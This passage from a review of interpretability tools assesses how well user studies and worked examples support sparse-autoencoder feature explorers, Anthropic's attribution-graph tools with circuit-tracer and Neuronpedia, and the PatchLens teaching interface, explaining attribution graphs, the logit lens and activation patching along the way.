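Li and colleagues describe two scenarios, which two domain experts completed. In one, the user enters "plant" (T1). GPT-4o suggests "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and the user adopts the longer query because more features match it closely. It may match better partly because it is worded like the feature descriptions.

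The strongest matches are in the early layers, and the user chooses the fourth (T2). On the map (T3), the user zooms in on a scientific region and then on an environmental cluster, which contains feature 983, "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tokens it promotes and those it responds to most are forms of the word "plant" (T4). But in one sample text with a high activation and little similarity to the description, "plant" means a factory. The user suspects that the feature mainly recognizes the word, while associating it with botany.

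To test this, the user enters text containing "plant" (T5), and the feature activates as expected. The user then has the model continue "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted" with the feature at several strengths (T6). Turning the feature up produces more botanical words, and turning it down shifts the text towards the surroundings and people's feelings.

The factory text is a discovery that is easy to miss in a long list of passages about vegetation. The two tests are weaker. A feature for the word and a feature for the concept would both activate on "plant", so the user needed a sentence about oaks or ferns that avoids the word. The garden prompt is likely to produce text about vegetation at any strength. A prompt about a car factory would have shown whether the feature can shift the text towards botany when the context is industrial.

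The other scenario includes a better test. The user starts from feature 6610, "references to superhero characters and their narratives", and selects names like Superman and Batman in a test text. The program finds three other features active on those names. One of them, 9638, also responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong. The user concludes that 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises and 6610 represents heroes in general. The test supports the conclusion about 9638, but the one about 6610 requires that 6610 respond to Hercules, and the written account doesn't mention whether it does.

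### What twelve students' ratings can show

For the user study, Li and colleagues recruited twelve undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models, but only three had experience in AI explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then chose a concept of their own and spent another 20 minutes finding and validating a feature for it. Afterward, they completed a questionnaire and an interview.

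The students rated ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The query view averaged 4.50, the steering view 4.58 and the overall workflow 4.67. Ease of learning had the lowest average, 4.33. Of the 120 answers, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and four were neutral. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is equivalent to four students choosing 5 instead of 4.

These ratings show that the students liked the workflow they were given and could follow it. They don't show that the students would choose these tasks in their own research, because no statement about a view covered whether they needed to do its task. A student who had never needed to refine a concept query before that day could honestly agree with the first of these statements, "The Concept Query View effectively helps me build and refine my concept queries". The students also rated ConceptViz on its own, not against Neuronpedia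 or whatever they would otherwise have used. They were just as positive about using the system again (4.67), but the team does not report whether any of them did.

The free exploration could have provided better evidence. The team had permission to record how participants used the system, so it could have reported which views they opened and skipped. Instead, it reports mostly their comments and doesn't say how many found a suitable feature for "negative emotions". The team also observed that some students preferred to browse the features and follow connections between them, which supports task T3 but does not fit a workflow that begins with a query. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the guided tasks to demonstrate the main functions, and that these tasks may not reflect the complexity of real research.

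*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for diagnosing faulty features and faulty descriptions. It lists three tasks: find pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily (T1), judge whether a feature's descriptions are faithful (T2), and decide whether the autoencoder or the description caused a failure (T3). These tasks also come from the literature, but the paper ties them to checks that researchers had reported making before the tool existed. T2, for instance, follows Bricken and colleagues' procedure for judging descriptions by hand.

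Three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort 16,384 features into five categories. Each assigned final categories to about a hundred features or fewer by hand, and the program extended their judgements to the rest. They liked how quickly it responded, and one who had done similar evaluations in spreadsheets said a tool like this would have been much more convenient. But on a score from 0 to 1 that weights the five categories equally, they reached only 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, while a simple automatic rule reached 0.36. Their hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so the score fell when the program extended them. A satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed this problem. The figures are approximate, because one of DECODE's authors settled the reference labels after consulting an AI model's suggestions.

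Kim and colleagues also recorded what the three researchers did. T2 includes checking each judgement against automatic scores, but two researchers largely ignored the scores, and the third never changed a judgement because of them. This is direct evidence that these users didn't need that part of the task. One researcher also wanted to enter custom text to see whether a feature would activate, which is T5 in ConceptViz. That request supports the task better than the students' average rating of 4.42 for the corresponding view.

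### Explorers that start from other questions

The SAE Semantic Explorer, which Yan and colleagues presented in November 2025, has three "analytical objectives" and no list of tasks. The team wants to find out whether features with similar directions have similar meanings, whether the arrangement of features reflects human categories, and how that arrangement changes from layer to layer. The objectives are more precise than ConceptViz's tasks about what the analyst wants to learn, but they are the team's own research questions. The team reports no consultation with other researchers and no user study, only its own exploratory examples.

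The team loaded two lists into the program, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories and one of 1,683 academic topics. The program draws a flat map and a graph. Each node in the graph is a small group of similar features, and the program links nodes that share features. One node, which connects the food features to the animal features, contains sugar, honey and bee.

Yan and colleagues added the graph because a flat map can misrepresent which features are close. In one of their examples, the map distorts the distance between two music-album features that are in fact nearest neighbours. This is a problem for T3 in ConceptViz because ConceptViz flattens its map the same way. In the superhero scenario, the user noticed feature 9638 because it lay near 6610 on the map.

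Marcílio-Jr and Eler object to starting from a concept, because a query helps an analyst validate a hypothesis but gives her little sense of what else the model has learned. They designed their Concept Explorer around three questions: what the main concepts are, which are the rarest, and how concepts interact. They don't explain where the questions came from, and they tested the program only on an example of their own. The program groups features by the wording of descriptions that a language model wrote, so it can show that two descriptions overlap but not that one concept influences another inside the model. The prompt for those descriptions marked the relevant words with double angle brackets, and one of the resulting groups includes features for "placeholder markers" like double angle brackets. That group could be a product of the prompt.

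Kim and colleagues similarly object that ConceptViz is unsuited to finding failures nobody suspects. Both objections are fair, but they concern a different goal from ConceptViz's. An analyst using it to find where a model represents superheroes doesn't need a survey of everything else in the model.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) start from a model's mistakes. They built SAEfarer, a program for studying models that sort texts into classes, such as news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They want it to help users find interesting features, understand them, and relate them to the model's predictions and errors. They don't number these aims or attribute them to anyone. Two of the three work at the bank Capital One, but they don't report consulting people there who use such models. An earlier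 workshop paper, *SAEfarer*, described a prototype with the same focus on predictions and errors.

To rank the features, the user chooses a predicted class and a true class. If she chooses "business" and "science and technology", the program takes the articles that activate each feature and calculates what share of them are science and technology articles that the model misclassified as business. A feature active in 200 articles, 30 of them with this error, scores 15 per cent. Neither a standard feature page nor ConceptViz connects features to errors in this way. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking shows only a correlation. Finding out whether a feature causes the error would require something like ConceptViz's T6.

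Five PhD students who researched interpretability or explainability tested SAEfarer. In a two-hour video call, each student had a tutorial, some practice, and 30 minutes to explore the news model. They could use the program as they liked, though they received some example questions. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave it an average of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good".

The participants' requests are more informative about the tasks than the score is. They wanted to read whole articles, partly because they could not tell from a short excerpt whether the model or the label was wrong. This is similar to T3-Vis's question about mislabeled examples. Most also wanted to see every feature active in a given text, and three wanted to search for features by the words they respond to. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that people who work with classifiers professionally might explore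 a model differently, and that nobody in the study used the program on their own data over a longer period.

### Use since publication

The ConceptViz user guide links to an online demonstration that runs on stored results for the superhero example. Visitors have to install the program on their own computers to explore any other concept. Even a complete log of clicks in the demonstration would therefore be weak evidence of which concepts people wanted to study.

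Other researchers have cited these explorers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites ConceptViz, and Kerrigan and colleagues discuss the SAE Semantic Explorer as related work. But no known published study describes outsiders using any of these programs to investigate a model. ConceptViz has been public for about a year, and the full SAEfarer paper is only weeks old. Kim and colleagues plan to release DECODE's code once a journal or conference accepts their paper.

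## Attribution-graph frontends, 2025–2026

A feature explorer helps an analyst find the features that respond to a concept, but it doesn't show how those features combine to produce an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Researchers at Anthropic presented their version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and its interface, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

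Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which later builders also used to try out their own tools. The model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

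### From a prompt to a graph

A transformer alternates attention layers with blocks of neurons that process the vector at each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features that are mostly inactive, but it predicts a block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for steps in the computation.

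Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

For a small research model with 18 layers, the team's largest substitute had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team had limited the test to prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. To correct the substitute's errors on each prompt under study, the team adds back the difference between what each block produced and what the features predicted. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can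 interpret. The team also fixes the attention weights at the values the original model used on that prompt. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute that output differently.

Fixing the attention also makes the effects between features linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}, where a_s is the activation of the source and w_{s→t} is a weight that stays constant for the prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds a threshold. A very small graph for the Dallas prompt might contain these edges, with invented numbers:

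| From | To | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Error node | "Texas" | – | – | 1 |
| "capital" | "say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin" | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "say Austin" | The output "Austin" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

The "Texas" feature receives 4 from "Dallas" and 1 from the error node, so its activation is 5. The "Say Austin" feature, which promotes "Austin" as the next token, receives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Half of this input comes through "Texas" and a sixth directly from "Dallas", so in this invented case the model both works out the state and uses a memorized link.

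A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the program prunes it. It divides the size of each edge by the total size of all edges into the same target, multiplies these shares along each path from a node to the output, and adds the results to get the node's influence. In the small graph, "Dallas" has a direct share of 1/6 and a share through "Texas" of 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, or about 57 per cent in total. The error node has 1/5 × 1/2, or 10 per cent. The program then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence.

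Ameisen and colleagues say they chose this threshold by hand to balance keeping important paths against making the graph readable. For one prompt about an invented acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. They warn that pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### What the analyst does with the graph

The rest of the work is manual. The analyst usually starts by clicking on the output to see which nodes contribute most to it, then follows the strongest edges backwards. For each feature, she opens a page similar to those in the feature browsers and writes a label.

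Many features in the early layers respond to a single word, and many in the late layers promote a single word, which makes them easy to label. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, so the analyst may also need to look at which features they connect to in the graph. When a feature seems important, she pins it, which copies it to a smaller graph beside the full one.

She then groups related features into "supernodes". In a prompt where the model had to complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three. They tried to automate the grouping with several kinds of clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. How they group features depends on what they want to claim about the prompt.

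For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths to "say Austin", one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and the other from "capital" through "say a capital". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Both guesses about how the model might answer were therefore partly right.

A graph describes the substitute model, so the last step is to test the graph by intervening on the original model. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The team then built a graph for the same question about Oakland, and replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from that graph. The model answered "Sacramento". The swap is a more demanding test than the suppressions because the graphs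 predict one particular answer that nothing else would lead the model to give.

### Intended users, time and success rate

Neither paper lists analyst tasks. Ameisen and colleagues say that the interface lets "a researcher" find and highlight the key mechanisms quickly, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as the one their own team uses. Ameisen and colleagues come closest to stating tasks when they say the interface should let analysts trace important paths, return to nodes and paths already explored, and bring up information about a feature when they need it. These operations are concrete enough that a critic could check whether the interface supports them. Ameisen and colleagues don't say how they chose them, but the most likely source is their own experience, since they built the graphs and the interface together.

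The public interface is a reduced version of the one Ameisen and colleagues used. They removed several analysis tools and kept what was useful for "inspecting labeled graphs". The internal version was for rapid exploration, with a grid of panels that researchers could rearrange to try out ideas. The first outside users therefore received a program designed for reading someone else's finished graph rather than making sense of a new one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that practitioners might want to rebuild some of the missing tools.

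The work is slow even for experts. Anthropic reports in its account of the research that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes "a few hours of human effort". Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn. They summarize all their key results in simplified diagrams so that readers can follow the paper without using the interface.

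Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, each success takes about twelve hours of work. Even in the successful cases, they think they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

This figure is far more informative than another well-chosen example, and none of the tool builders in the earlier sections gave a comparable one. It is rough, though, because Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also invented the method and had the full interface, so a newcomer might do worse.

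### The three functions of circuit-tracer

At first, outsiders could explore Anthropic's graphs but had no library for making their own. On 29 May 2025, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, released a free software library for this, with help from two of the original papers' authors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lists three uses for the library: tracing circuits by generating graphs; visualizing, annotating and sharing the graphs; and testing hypotheses by changing the values of features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three functions.

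The wording describes what the software does, whatever the user wants to find out, although it resembles a task list. Hanna and colleagues don't say which questions people use the library to answer, or whether all of those questions require a graph.

They justify building it by pointing to a gap in existing software. They divide the work into four steps: training the substitute, finding the graph, displaying and annotating it, and intervening. Many libraries existed for the first step, but only one covered the other three, and it didn't allow interactive annotation. They note that researchers had published a great deal on individual features but very little on how features connect, which they attribute to the technical difficulty of finding circuits.

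That explanation is plausible, but researchers may also have avoided circuits because reading one takes hours and often fails. A better library spares them the programming, but they still have to read the circuit. Hanna and colleagues report no interviews, survey or user study that could distinguish between the two explanations.

Attribution-graph frontends remove a lot of programming. Earlier software required a dataset and a performance metric, whereas circuit-tracer needs a single prompt. It runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a small model fits on a free online computer. The URL stores every pinned and grouped feature, so a user can copy her groups from the display into code and intervene on them.

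The team carried out both of the paper's case studies, which repeat on Gemma 2 2B what Anthropic had found in a different model. In the first, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent as the answer to the Dallas question. When the team multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and raised the "California" features to ten times their original values, "Sacramento" rose to 30 per cent and "Austin" fell to 9 per cent. In the second, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in Spanish, but switched to English when the team suppressed the features for Spanish text.

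These are good tests of whether the library works, since the team knew roughly what it should find, but they show less about whether it helps someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Hanna and colleagues also want to make circuit tracing accessible "regardless of technical experience". A web page that needs no code helps, but a beginner still has to decide what an unfamiliar feature means. Some of the researchers who promoted the method apparently saw this problem, since they released a two-part video course, "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", in August 2025.

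### Thousands of graphs on Neuronpedia

The web page is part of Neuronpedia. A user types a prompt, and a few seconds later the site displays a graph with its own URL. On 13 June, fifteen days after the release, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. In early August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put the number at over 7,000 in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a review by researchers from five organizations. That seems to be the latest published count.

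The two figures imply more than 300 graphs a day at first and about 40 a day afterwards. LSTMVis had a similar burst of attention when it came out. Forty a day is still respectable for such a specialized tool, but the count doesn't show whether users went on to analyze the graphs. Generating a graph takes seconds and understanding it takes hours, so someone who typed in five prompts out of curiosity adds more to the count than someone who spent a week on one. The number of graphs saved with labels and groups would be much more informative. Neuronpedia lets people save these, but neither source reports how many did.

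Neuronpedia's additions suggest where the original interface fell short. For the first ten weeks, users could build and label a graph on the site but couldn't test it there. In August 2025, Lin announced that users could now suppress or strengthen a feature or a whole group of features from within the graph. In his demonstration on the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. He calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the two steps, though not proof.

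Users can also bring in a feature that isn't in the graph, such as one for California. This matters because a graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, and an inactive feature sometimes explains the answer. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognizes a name. These features are inactive for a question about Michael Jordan, so they are missing from its graph. The team found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Making such comparisons is a separate task that none of circuit-tracer's three functions covers.

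Lin also added a way to spread out graphs of more than 16 tokens and scroll them sideways, because they were too cramped. Qwen3 4B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Lin hoped people would compare this written reasoning with the model's internal steps. But prompts for the model could have at most 64 tokens, which is barely enough for a question and the start of an answer.

Researchers can also upload graphs made with their own software. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and EleutherAI, a research group, had both done so by June. They had written their own programs for finding graphs, so they used Neuronpedia only to display them.

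Goodfire's project is the clearest case in the August review of people outside Anthropic using attribution graphs to answer a question. Goodfire wanted to know how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. The graph contained features that acted as rules of thumb. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this problem.

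An earlier study of the same behaviour, without transcoders, had given a somewhat different account. The Goodfire team suspected that the way transcoders are trained had made their features so narrow, and thought that graphs for many different years might give a more general picture. The team used its own internal software, so the result supports the method more than any particular interface.

Another study in the review examined how Llama 3.2 1B processes ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The two researchers used graphs to find features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing related features altered how the model continued. One of the researchers, Hanna, also helped build the tool.

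### Automatic labels and groups

Labelling and grouping take most of the analyst's time, and Hanna and colleagues call both "highly manual". Tool builders and outsiders have tried to automate them, with more success at labelling than at grouping.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable in general. Neuronpedia's existing labels were also too long for a crowded graph, and they often described the wrong thing. A feature in a late layer may matter because of the word it makes the model output next, but the usual labelling method is based mainly on the words where the feature is active. In June 2025, Lin therefore introduced a method that also gives the labelling model the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. For a feature active just before the number 8, the old method produced the label "citation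 numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the new method produced "say 8".

These short labels became the default for the later layers in graphs of Gemma 2 2B. Lin acknowledged that the method may miss patterns that span longer texts, though he had not found an example.

Human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from example texts, then charted exactly when each feature was active across every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The charts showed that many of the labels were mistaken. For instance, one feature had been labelled as representing a sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse because the answer ends in 5 in both cases, but in a graph the sum is a result and the addition is an intermediate step. There is no complete chart of this kind for ordinary language, so similar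 mistakes in a graph about refusals would be much harder to notice.

Grouping is harder to automate because the right groups depend on the question. Probe prompting, a method developed outside these organizations, groups features by how they behave on new sentences. For the Dallas prompt, a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person approves them. The program then runs sentences like "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and records where each feature is most active. A feature that nearly always peaks on "Dallas" goes in the "Dallas" group, and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" goes in the "say Austin" group. The program sorted 39 features into 13 groups.

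The developer had first worked through the Dallas graph by hand, spending several days printing out and annotating activations. This is one of the few descriptions of an outsider using such a graph, and it suggests that Anthropic's estimate of a "few hours" applies to people with practice.

The groups look sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. The developer scored five graphs by how much of the influence passed through the selected features, and most of it did. As the developer points out, this score barely changes when the same features are grouped differently, so it can't show that the groups are right. Features in the same group did behave more alike than features grouped by ordinary clustering. The method failed on a French prompt until the developer added French test sentences and corrected some of the result by hand. The developer planned interventions, which Lin had just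 made easier, but had not yet run them.

Probe prompting could also make unexpected steps harder to find. It takes its concepts from the prompt and from what a language model would predict, so a step that nobody expected fits none of its groups. An analyst who reads features one at a time might still come across it.

In the August review, Lindsey and colleagues list automatic grouping and testing among the open questions, and ask how well language models, given suitable instructions, could interpret a graph. They also want ways to merge graphs for many prompts, since one graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds two numbers in general. Circuit-Motifs addresses a related need by looking for recurring patterns in Neuronpedia's graphs.

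### Unexplained errors and missing attention

Error nodes limit what even a careful analyst can learn. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malicious software written in jumbled capitals and misspellings. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal's source. They think this is unsurprising, since the substitute model had seen little text of that kind. It is still a serious weakness, because strange prompts are often the ones people most want to understand.

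Their defence is that the graph at least shows how much is missing. They measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt instead of to errors. In the invented Dallas graph, the score would be 0.9 if "Dallas" and "capital" depend only on their own words. For a real prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Larger transcoders also raise the score, though with diminishing returns. By the August review, several groups had trained their own transcoders, but Lindsey and colleagues still found that errors were in many cases "simply too prevalent" to trace the important paths.

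Better features would not fix the missing attention. The method takes the attention weights as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which the model finds a word that had followed "Aunt", though older methods could already explain that step. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

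Ameisen and colleagues reply that they chose case studies in which attention was not central, and concede that in many other cases the graphs were "essentially useless". This probably explains some of the cases in which the method gave no satisfying insight. Later in 2025, Kamath and other researchers, including several from the original team, published an extension that also traces attention. By August nobody had reproduced it on a freely available model, but in 2026 Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia.

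### Can the analyst find the story she expects?

A pruned graph has far more nodes than anyone will draw in a diagram, so the analyst decides which to keep, what to call them and which to group together. An analyst who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin can look for features that fit "Texas", group them and leave out the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". They include features with several unrelated meanings in a group if one of the meanings fits. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They did not measure whether their groups were coherent, and left readers to judge.

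Lindsey and colleagues' partial answer is that they settled labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust a group until it passed the test. They could still have chosen a group because it fit the explanation they expected, but a group chosen for that reason should often fail the test.

How often it would fail depends on the test, and some tests are easy to pass. In the invented graph, removing "Texas" lowers the input to "say Austin" from 6 to 3 by simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention on the real model will almost certainly confirm such a direct effect if attention is held fixed. Testing effects further on is more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

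The analyst also has some choice in how to run the test. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also usually tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Results found this way exaggerate how much the features matter in normal operation.

They also ran a more systematic check that didn't depend on anyone's groups. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the graph's prediction. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. This is good support for the graphs in general, although the substitute's predictions became much worse many layers away from a change.

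The best evidence that analysts don't only find what they expect comes from a test in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected the model to improvise the second line and pick a rhyme when it reached the end. Instead, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The team could change the last word of the second line by suppressing these features and adding one for "green" at the line break. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

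However, one surprise doesn't show how often a wrong explanation goes unnoticed. To find out, analysts would need to study models in which someone else had hidden the answer. Lindsey and colleagues propose something close to this in the August review. They suggest giving analysts models with secret knowledge to uncover, and measuring how long people using different tools take to correctly explain a new behaviour after noticing it.

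## PatchLens and the study of users before design, 2026

LSTMVis's designers postponed designing for end users, the people who use language models but have never trained one. Most later tools are also for people who build or study models. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a browser interface for people with no background in machine learning. Before designing it, they watched thirteen such people use one of its two techniques. ConceptViz's designers instead worked from the literature and consulted experts only once they had a program to show them.

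### The logit lens and activation patching

Researchers normally run both techniques with code. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. A transformer usually converts its vectors into word probabilities only after the last layer, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the formula as p = softmax(W_U LN(h)), where h is the vector at one layer and position, LN rescales it, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

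Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, "Paris" and "France", and its vectors hold a score for each, in that order. If we ignore the rescaling, a vector of (1, 2) at a middle layer gives "France" a probability of 0.73. A vector of (3, 1) at the last layer gives "Paris" 0.88, so the prediction has changed from the country to the city. Lincroft and colleagues give a similar example from a real model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

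A word near the top of such a list may have no effect on the answer, because later layers can overwrite it. The model can also rely on information that never appears as a likely word. Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another to test whether the model uses what the vector contains.

The test takes three runs. In the first two, the model completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In the third, the model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but the program replaces the layer-20 vector at the end of "Colosseum" with the one from "Tower". The model now outputs "Paris", so replacing that one vector is enough to change the answer. Swapping "Texas" features for "California" features in an attribution graph works on the same principle, but replaces selected features instead of a whole vector.

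If the model had still answered "Rome", the relevant information might have been at another layer or position. So researchers repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

### The workshop with philosophy students

The thirteen participants were graduate students in philosophy at a summer school on AI. Most had used language models but first learned about transformers there. They worked through a tutorial on the logit lens and then explored a question of their own with a smaller Llama model. PatchLens did not exist yet, so they used a notebook, a document for running short pieces of code one at a time. Lincroft and colleagues collected surveys and field notes.

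Ten students finished, and nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the intermediate layers, and entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result is suggestive, but one prompt can't establish that the model has a stereotype about pilots. The student recognised this and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

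Other students also struggled to design and carry out experiments that would support a general claim, though they wrote single prompts without much trouble. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the barrier was experiment design rather than the technique itself. The workshop supports this only partly, because the notebook made students chain Python commands together even for simple questions. A student who never tested forty prompts may have known which forty to test but not how to write the code. The best evidence for the team's conclusion comes from a student who generated many variants of a prompt and then had too many graphs to read.

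When the team asked what they would like in a tool, several students also wanted to intervene on the model to test whether it uses the information that the lens reveals. T3-Vis's designers had asked researchers a similar question about an imagined tool. The philosophy students' answers are better evidence of a need, because the students had just reached the limits of a real technique. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) acknowledges that ELIA, another tool for language models, might need richer interventions too.

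### Five challenges and five goals

Lincroft and colleagues set out five design challenges and derive a design goal from each. The workshop provided an observation relevant to every challenge:

| Challenge | Observation in the workshop | Design goal |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Internal values have no readable form, and the usual charts assume training | Ten of the 13 students barely knew heat maps, and students struggled to relate one to the model | G1: Show each vector as words, arranged by layer and position |
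| C2: An intervention is only one part of an experiment | Students could write a prompt but struggled to design a general test | G2: Guide users through experiments before they work alone |
| C3: A result that informs a researcher can look like a malfunction to a learner | Students could not establish how general their results were | G3: Accept any prompt, but begin with prompts that are known to give clear results |
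| C4: Results do not carry their own justification | Several students declined to judge the technique, or trusted it because of the instructors | G4: Explain next to each result what it does and does not show |
| C5: The model under study does not behave like a familiar chatbot | Students did not expect a prediction at every word, and some doubted that the model was relevant to their questions | G5: Offer large models, and explain the differences first |

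The team also drew on earlier research and on the nature of the techniques. C3 has the weakest link to the workshop, because the students never tried patching and so never saw a patch fail. Support for C3 came later, when a participant in the evaluation said of patching, "I don't think I got it to work".

G1 to G5 are requirements for the software and its teaching material, much like the Language Interpretability Tool's design principles. They don't specify what a user wants to find out, and the project changed direction on that point. The students came to the workshop with research questions, but the team noticed that the exercise also changed how the students thought about language models, and decided to build an educational tool.

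The interface meets G1 with a grid that has a row for each token and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists its most likely words. The user patches by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, and a third grid shows the result. A guided activity supplies tested prompts and hints.

Each patch covers one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Testers later asked to patch several places at once, but the team declined in order to keep the concept clear, which is reasonable in a teaching tool. The student with the pilot prompt would still have no systematic way to check whether the result was general, even though this was the difficulty best documented in the workshop.

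### Tests of PatchLens

Ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school tried the first complete version for two hours with a worksheet. Nine filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave the tool an average score of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The students could not find their way around the program without outside help, so the team moved the worksheet's guidance into it. Two students lost confidence in the tool after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The team fixed that problem but kept the dense grid that two students had found crowded.

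Lincroft and colleagues then recruited people online with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular program that teaches how a transformer is built. Afterwards, the PatchLens group answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The team calls this result inconclusive and notes that it does not rule out a real advantage for Transformer Explainer.

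The questions had to be answerable after using either tool, so they cover topics such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers. None is about what a logit lens shows or what can be concluded from a successful patch, so the study doesn't test whether PatchLens helps people design an experiment or judge its result.

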